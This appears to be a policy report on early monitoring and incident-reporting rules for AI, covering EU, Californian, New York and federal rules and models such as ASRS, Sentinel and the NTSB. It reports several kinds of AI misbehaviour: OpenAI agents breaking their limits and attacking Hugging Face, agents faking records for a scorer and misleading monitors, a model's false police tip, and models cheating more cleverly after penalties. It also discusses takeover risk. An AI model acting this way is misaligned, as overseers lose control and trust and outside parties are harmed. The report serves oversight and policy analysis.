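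Famous mistakes like this one may make governments seem to overreact more often than they do. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and checked each against later evidence. Only four were false alarms: the swine flu campaign, a warning label for the sweetener saccharin, the reluctance to allow irradiated food, and advice to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

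Hansen and Tickner discuss the same 88 cases and explain why the others did not qualify. In about a third, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, was on the critics' list, but a US government assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, the science was still uncertain. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

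Hansen and colleagues conclude that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their method supports a weaker conclusion. They counted a case as a false alarm only if they had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Scientists rarely prove that something is safe. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many regulations could therefore be mistaken without counting as false alarms. Excluding the uncertain and unregulated cases leaves about 29 real risks and four false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about one in eight, compared with one in 22 for the full list.

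Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raises a more basic objection. He agrees that testing precaution against past cases is an excellent idea, but argues that Hansen and colleagues labelled some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the 29 belong in the uncertain group, and the share of false alarms among the settled cases is higher than one in eight.

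The sample is also unsuitable for estimating how often precaution goes wrong, because most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Critics had an incentive to list as many mistakes as they could, including doubtful ones, which would make the share of genuine false alarms look small. Regulators may also have made mistakes that no critic wrote about. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to follow every rule in a random sample of precautionary rules.

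Hansen and Tickner claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their missed dangers come from a series of reports written to collect such cases. Neither the list of false alarms nor the list of missed dangers shows how common these mistakes are. Their definition also counts a response as a false alarm only if there was no risk, so it would exclude a rule that cost far too much to reduce a small but real danger.

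Hansen and Tickner's definition covers bans, restrictions and labels, but not decisions to study a suspected risk further. A company or government that had monitored a harmless product for ten years would not appear in their data. The study therefore provides evidence about the downsides of restricting too early, but very little about the downsides of monitoring too early.

### Resilience, evidence and warning shots

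Many of the 88 cases came from a 1995 book by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In an earlier book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), he had compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means building a general ability to recover from whatever happens. Wildavsky thought that societies facing unpredictable dangers should rely mainly on resilience, because money spent on preventing the wrong danger doesn't help when a different one occurs.

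Wildavsky's argument counts strongly against building a specialised monitor for each imagined AI failure, but much less against logs, complaint lines and investigators, which are useful for many failures. Resilience depends on some kind of detection, because people can't recover from a failure they haven't noticed. It also depends on surviving the first mistake, so his approach is weakest when people might not survive it.

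Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. If harm grows only as fast as adoption, its doubling time could be a year or more, and the model's threshold would rise to at least 0.74. But they favour resilience and want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails, so they oppose early restrictions far more than early monitoring.

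The incidents of 2026 partly fit their view. Most caused limited harm, as one would expect if dangerous uses spread slowly. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which didn't require slow-moving organisations to adopt them first. For failures of this kind, the number of agents a developer runs in tests matters more than the number of hospitals and banks that have signed contracts.

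In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that regulators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and set out 15 goals for doing so. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend rules that generate evidence, including a system for reporting harmful events after release.

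A reporting rule comes close to resolving the evidence dilemma, because a rule that produces information is useful even if the feared risk turns out to be small. But it still has some of the problems above, since it needs a definition of what to report, and companies may collect only what that definition covers.

Others doubt that a clear warning will come in time. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". A warning shot is an incident that reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. Globaia quotes Cotra's estimate that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, and later ones might conceal the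 evidence of what they did.

Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, is even more alarmed. In a series of lectures in 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He thinks recent events are roughly what he would expect shortly before a disaster, so people should react immediately. He also warns that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, which would make future warnings harder to see.

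Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable events can supply a probability, and that any number is a personal judgement. Cotra's "more than half of the way" is also a judgement. Still, their argument shows a limit of the timing model, which assumes that a first failure occurs, people learn from it, and harm then grows gradually, whereas a takeover would leave no second chance to build the monitor.

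Suppose a single failure would cost 10,000 units and a working monitor would prevent it. Building early would then be worthwhile whenever *p* × *q* exceeded 0.0012. Almost any monitor would appear to meet that threshold, even a useless one if people overestimate its *q*. If agents learn to hide what they are doing, *q* could be close to zero, and a larger monitoring budget won't help unless it funds a different way to observe them. Cotra's worry therefore supports starting early, while agents still leave clear traces, but it also means that a lack of alerts doesn't prove safety.

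People may also ignore clear warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* traces a series of signals back to November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign that had used Claude, and argues that nearly all of them led to nothing. On this account, an adequate response was missing, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

### Watching and restricting are separate decisions

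Much of the disagreement about acting early concerns restrictions, such as delaying a release or banning a use, which usually cost far more than monitoring. Suppose a restriction that would completely prevent the failure in the model costs 5 units a month, compared with 0.5 for the monitor. Over 24 months the restriction costs 120 units, three times the harm it could prevent even if the failure were certain. The same evidence could therefore justify a monitor but not a restriction.

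If the harm could reach 10,000 units, the restriction would be worth imposing at a probability of 1.2%, and someone who shared Christiano's fears would want it immediately. Two people who disagree completely about the restriction can still agree to build the monitor, because the monitor is worth having at a much lower probability or level of harm. Its findings may also bring their estimates closer together.

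The decision to monitor a risk and the decision to act on it affect each other. Thyroid scans led to unnecessary surgery, while in the tobacco debate, calls for more research became a reason not to act. Agreeing to monitor a risk doesn't protect against either mistake.

One remedy, as with the grounding rule for aircraft, is to agree in advance on how to respond to each finding. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes company and government frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific protective measures. The hospital could do this on a small scale. If cancellations reached twice their usual level for three days, the agent would lose access to bookings until a manager had checked them. A single odd entry would lead only to a note in the file. The hospital would need to revise these levels as staff learned what normal use is.

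There are also steps between monitoring and a ban. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, because they can form cancer-causing compounds. A ban might have led to more cases of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. According to Hansen and Tickner, the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that keeps these compounds from forming. It tested bacon from the plants and gave those that failed a chance to correct their methods. Within a year after testing began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds.

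## What must AI developers report now, and when does the clock start?

Most binding rules on AI incidents set a deadline for notifying an authority, counted from when the developer learns of the incident. As of December 2026, such duties apply in the European Union to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and in California to developers of similar models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has asked developers for more than these laws require, including reports of near misses, but developers may decline.

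| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (binding, but postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No | Only tests in real-world conditions |
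| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No | Not specified |
| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Companies that signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No | Probably, if the harm qualifies |
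| California, SB 53 (binding) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Only some deception of the developer | Yes, except deception that a test was meant to elicit |
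| New York, RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | Much the same as California | Determination or reasonable belief; accounts differ | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | Not specified | Publication "as early as feasible" | Affected parties, federal agencies and, where appropriate, the public | Yes | Yes |

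### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The limits in the table are the latest permitted dates. A provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

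Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so these duties will have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The postponement does not apply to general-purpose models. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Providers of these models have had to track, document and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

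"Without undue delay" is vague, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. A company that signs it promises a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company also promises updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55.

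The code's clock starts when a company learns that its own model was involved, which may be after the incident is discovered. Hugging Face had announced by 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

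### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
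- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm, and the law excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

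Every frontier developer that has trained a sufficiently large model has to report, regardless of revenue. But the law sets penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, only for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary once a year, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A developer can therefore comply without the public learning which model failed. SB 53 may shorten the time before the state learns of an incident without shortening the time before the public does.

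New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law differs in scope because it exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York kept both the deception trigger and its exception for evaluations.

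New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but accounts differ on when it starts. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, counts from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that one has. This difference could matter more than the change from 15 days to three. Suppose engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on Monday, but the company's lawyers need three weeks to decide whether it meets the legal definition. If reasonable belief starts the clock, the report is due on Thursday. If a formal determination starts it, the report is due three weeks after that, and the company partly controls the date.

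California also protects employees who raise concerns, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists as another difference from New York. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can do this before the company decides that an incident has occurred. But an engineer who notices agents exchanging messages without permission may find it hard to show a danger on that scale.

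### The ten federal practices

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 covers more of an incident than the state laws do. A law firm's summary in National Law Review (2026) divides the guidance's ten practices into five phases.

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should give agents only the access their task requires, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They should also rehearse incidents, set up a channel for outsiders' reports, and have a fast way to stop an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised letting the evaluation continue.

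**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should write down what each agent may do and where. They should monitor the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as the computers and network, and keep logs where the agent cannot change them. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that only an agent outside its permitted area would encounter. A canary can reveal an unfamiliar failure because it responds to where the agent goes, whatever the reason. Operators should also test whether agents can mislead the monitors, as some misled the models that METR used to read their transcripts.

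The Mitiga co-founder who wrote for TechRadar objects that this list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act on other systems. Logs from those systems would be useful evidence because they can record the agent's requests without relying on what the agent reports. A developer that had checked which outside organisations its agents contacted could have found several of the 2026 incidents.

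**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** Operators should preserve model weights, logs and the actions that safeguards blocked, which would let them count near misses. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family. The operator should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and look for the same failure elsewhere. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also cover the failure of a monitor. An operator that followed this advice would treat a silent monitor as a reason to shut down the agents.

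**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified versions and confirm that monitoring and shutdown work. They should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, although this tests only the repair of one known fault. After a failure during training, operators should avoid any repair that rewards the behaviour or makes it harder to detect, a danger Christiano also describes.

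Practices 8 to 10 ask operators to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. They also ask operators, after meeting any legal duties, to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, not just which system it entered.

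The agencies call the document voluntary, but it could gain legal force indirectly. The law firm expects courts, insurers and customers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. Under SB 53, California may also designate federal guidance as an alternative way to comply, and a developer that chose this option would break state law if it did not follow the guidance. However, the federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as California's, and guidance without a fixed reporting deadline probably would not meet that condition.

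MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main handbook on incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine what logs investigators need, but it has set no deadlines for any of this work.

### From the October demand to the December milestones

The current federal policy began with an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies announced on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of its own board receive the findings. A company could therefore keep all four commitments without telling the government or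 a victim about an incident.

WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the steps could become law.

In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force took a harder line and told companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without a rule, a company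 that reports late faces no defined penalty, though it risks the government's displeasure and perhaps the loss of government contracts.

The task force has 120 days from the meeting, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

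On 12 November the task force discussed two kinds of reporting. CNA reports that Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". That protection would help banks and power companies that suffer an attack, but it would not necessarily encourage the developer whose agent caused the attack to come forward. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was scheduled to expire a month after the discussion.

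The latest step came on 3 December, when the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls on unexpected access to other systems |
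| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These milestones could speed up detection if the new teams and auditors read agents' logs, but none sets a deadline for reporting incidents outside the company. Congress is considering a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

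### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Comparing the attack with the four triggers shows how he could have reached that conclusion.

| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack |
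|---|---|
| Misuse or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Agents breached their limits, but with no known death or injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception trigger comes closest to applying. The law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exception may not have applied. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, and the false records that METR and Redwood found were aimed at an automated scorer. Whether the attack demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic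 risk is also a matter of judgement. Cotra, who saw it as more than halfway to an AI takeover, would presumably say it did.

A high threshold has some advantages, since a state office could easily overlook serious cases if it received all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating. But according to the law's findings, reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A law that requires reports only after death, injury or enormous damage will usually leave out the early incidents from which officials could learn about such risks.

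### When does a developer "discover" an incident?

Even if the attack had qualified, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. SB 53 does not define discovery, so it is unclear whether the clock starts when an engineer sees an alert, when an executive hears of it or when someone understands what it means. The table applies each deadline to four dates from OpenAI's account, assuming the law covered what staff knew at the time.

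| Possible date of discovery | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents using the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace unusual activity to the agents | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

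Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring any of these reports forward by 12 days, while moving the date of discovery from 20 July to 26 May would bring it forward by 55 days. The attack began on 11 July, so a report filed immediately on 20 July would still have come nine days after it started. If the clock had started on 26 May, the 15-day deadline would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the attack.

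An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's responders had seen the evidence and let the evaluation continue, and a state official with less technical knowledge might have accepted their judgement. The report would have helped only if someone outside the company had asked why the agents could still reach the internet.

Officials may also have difficulty checking whether a developer met the deadline. SB 53 lists four items for the reporting form: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. IRMI gives the same four for New York. Neither list includes the date of discovery, so unless the state asks for it, officials can't tell whether a developer was slow to find an incident or broke the law by waiting too long to report it. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's late notice to Australia.

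### The Philadelphia tip would have met a 15-day deadline

The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police is a useful test of reporting deadlines because all its dates are known, though it would not qualify as a critical safety incident under either state law. The table counts from 18 July, when the model submitted the tip.

| Rule, if it had applied | Latest date to tell the police | Days after the tip |
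|---|---|---|
| 15 days from discovery | 13 October | 87 |
| What Anthropic did | 7 October | 81 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 1 October | 75 |
| Immediately on discovery | 28 September | 72 |
| A weekly review that finds the tip, then 15 days | 9 August | 22 |

Anthropic took nine days after discovery, so it would have met California's deadline with six days to spare. But 72 of the 81 days (89%) had passed before any deadline that runs from discovery would have started. New York's deadline would have shortened the delay by six days. A weekly review of the model's submissions would have shortened it by at least 59 days, even with California's longer deadline.

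The calculation assumes that the review would have recognised the problem. A simple check against the model's instructions might have missed it. To recognise it, a person or a program would have had to identify which real organisations had received something from the model.

### Which rules make developers look?

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a developer for not searching. If a law had covered the breaches Anthropic found in its old transcripts, each discovery would have started a reporting deadline, while a competitor that hadn't read its own transcripts would have had no deadline.

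EU law partly addresses this. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which amounts to active surveillance. But like Article 73, it depends on the postponed high-risk rules. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models also agree to consider ways of finding serious incidents, such as checking police and media reports, social media and incident databases. Those sources might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, but they would not have revealed a tip in a police spam folder or an agent's entry into a system whose owner had noticed nothing.

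The federal practices and the White House accord are both voluntary. The practices recommend much closer monitoring of agents, including those being tested, and the accord's signatories commit to something similar.

SB 53 lies somewhere in between. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million. If a company writes that it reviews its agents' logs every week, California can hold it to that promise. But the law does not specify what developers must review or how often, so a company that commits to less monitoring has fewer obligations.

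## How should an AI incident-monitoring institution be designed?

Reporting rules achieve little unless someone reads the reports, compares them and can find out what they omit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools, and that treating them as one produces schemes too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The United States already divides similar work among separate institutions in aviation and medicine. Three of them are useful models for AI: a confidential reporting system, a network for searching health records, and an accident investigator.

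### Confidential reports: the Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA began collecting reports of close calls. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read them and sometimes phone a reporter for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keep no copy. NASA puts anonymous versions in a public database, and if a hazard looks urgent, it alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

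Pilots also get some protection from penalties in return for reporting. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was unintentional and the pilot sent the report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

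The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust it. The evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since ASRS began in 1976, but altitude alarms, better engines and better training also contributed, and there is no comparable airspace without ASRS. The reports also lack a denominator, so they can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs.

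In AI, the person with the most to report may be an engineer, an outside evaluator or an employee of a firm that uses agents. A promise not to fine the developer would give its engineers little reason to report, because the company would have paid the fine. For them, the equivalent of a pilot's immunity would be protection from dismissal and from lawsuits for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

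### Searching records where they are: FDA Sentinel

Sentinel, which the FDA uses to study drug risks, searches insurance claims and health records. Insurers and hospital systems keep this data on their own computers and convert it to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these partners. Each one runs it and returns totals, such as how many patients took a drug and how many of them then had a heart attack. Because the totals include patients who came to no harm, Sentinel can be used to calculate how often harm occurs, which ASRS cannot.

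Sentinel has detected at least one risk that was too small for a trial to find. In 2013 the FDA changed the product information for RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine, after a Sentinel study found 1 to 1.5 extra cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants vaccinated. About 35,000 infants received the vaccine in the main trial before approval, so at that rate the trial would have produced about half an extra case at most.

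Sentinel's findings are not always final. In 2012 the FDA used it to investigate a surge of bleeding reports about a new blood thinner, dabigatran, and found that bleeding was no more common than with the older drug warfarin. A later study that corrected for more differences between the patients found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran. Sentinel also took years to build. The FDA started in 2008, ran a pilot from 2009 and launched the full system in 2016.

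An AI version could send every developer the same question, such as how many times per million runs an agent entered an outside organisation's system without authorisation last quarter. Developers would search their own logs and return only the counts, which would protect customers' privacy and trade secrets. But they would be counting their own failures, so they would have more reason to hide them than an insurer has to hide a drug's side effects. An outside auditor would therefore need to rerun the search on a sample of the logs.

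### Investigation without blame: the National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates transport accidents but can't make rules or punish anyone. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators can demand records and testimony. They also ask the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to supply experts, but they exclude lawyers for people seeking damages. The board publishes the facts, a probable cause and recommendations, usually after one to two years. The law bars its report from evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can admit the factual records its investigators collect.

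The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure measures influence rather than lives saved, and it doesn't reflect the long delays before some recommendations were adopted. The NTSB first called for automatic train controls after a collision in 1969, and American railways finished installing them in 2020.

The investigators from METR and Redwood who examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the company's response. An AI equivalent of the NTSB, with the same powers, would have set its own scope and could have demanded the records that showed why staff let the evaluation continue.

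The NTSB's practice of using experts from the parties to an accident may work poorly for AI incidents. When an airline, a manufacturer and a pilots' union all supply experts, each has a reason to challenge the others' mistakes. In an AI incident, a single developer may have built the agent, run it and recorded what it did. If the organisation harmed by the agent has its own experts, they could provide some of the missing scrutiny.

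### What AI would have to supply

| Model | Log retention | Agent attribution | Access to developers' records | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports (ASRS) | Long enough to check a report | Helps outsiders name the right developer | Not needed to receive reports | Analysts who can recognise a new failure mode in a written account |
| Searches of distributed records (Sentinel) | Years, in a common format | Links each action to a model version | Developers run the searches; auditors check samples | Programmers at the centre and at each developer |
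| Investigation (NTSB) | Everything relevant, from the moment of recognition | Shows whose records to demand | Legal power to compel | Investigators who can rerun and study agents |

Every model's logs should be kept for longer than incidents take to detect. Among the ten episodes from 2026 with dates, the longest known disclosure lag was seven to eight months. A year of logs would have been enough for all ten, but the common 90-day limit would have been too short for several. Incidents that take longer to discover are not on that list yet, so a year may also prove too short.

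Keeping records for longer exposes more private information. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after an organisation has replaced names with codes. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping customer conversations for less time than complete logs of their tests, which involve few customers.

Agent attribution means being able to trace an action to the agent that took it and the organisation that ran that agent. Reliable attribution might have saved up to four days between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's recognition of its own agents, though it would not have prevented the attack. A label that the agent attaches to its own messages would be of little use if the agent could remove it, so the operator's network would have to add the label. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes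 the AI INSIGHT Act, a bill that would let federal agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit those agents' access, monitor them and shut them off.

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and they identified other gaps. According to the published abstracts (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual steps of incident response still apply to agents, but that each step now has a specific weakness. For example, he said that signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning, and that responders have to contain an agent through its permissions.

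The second weakness changes how responders stop an incident. Disconnecting an infected computer often contains an ordinary attack, but an agent may hold passwords and access tokens for a dozen services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants therefore asked for ways to contain agents by revoking their permissions and credentials. Participants also said that an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, so one clean rerun proves little. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 50, investigators would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior again. They would also need the exact version of the model, which its vendor may control.

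NIST plans to set up a standing group of government, industry and civil-society participants, and a task group on what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, divide future guidance between attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The two sets of guidance would need a shared first step for incidents whose cause is still unknown.

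### The main proposals

GovAI, whose policy brief appeared in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution.
5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
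6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report their own failures under stated conditions.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes stronger powers over a narrower range of dangers. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot help a technically skilled person who lacks security expertise to exploit software flaws. Evidence that the system had helped such a person do so would be reportable even if no attack followed.

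The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the system and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. This last power goes well beyond those of the NTSB, which can only make recommendations.

The 24-hour deadline would have changed little after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it recognised the agents as its own. Ortega's definition of an incident could have made a larger difference, but the proposal covers only publicly released systems. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. If OpenAI had formally claimed that its test agents could not use the internet, the claim would have failed on about 26 May, when an internal team saw them using it. A report would have been due the next day, more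 than six weeks before the attack.

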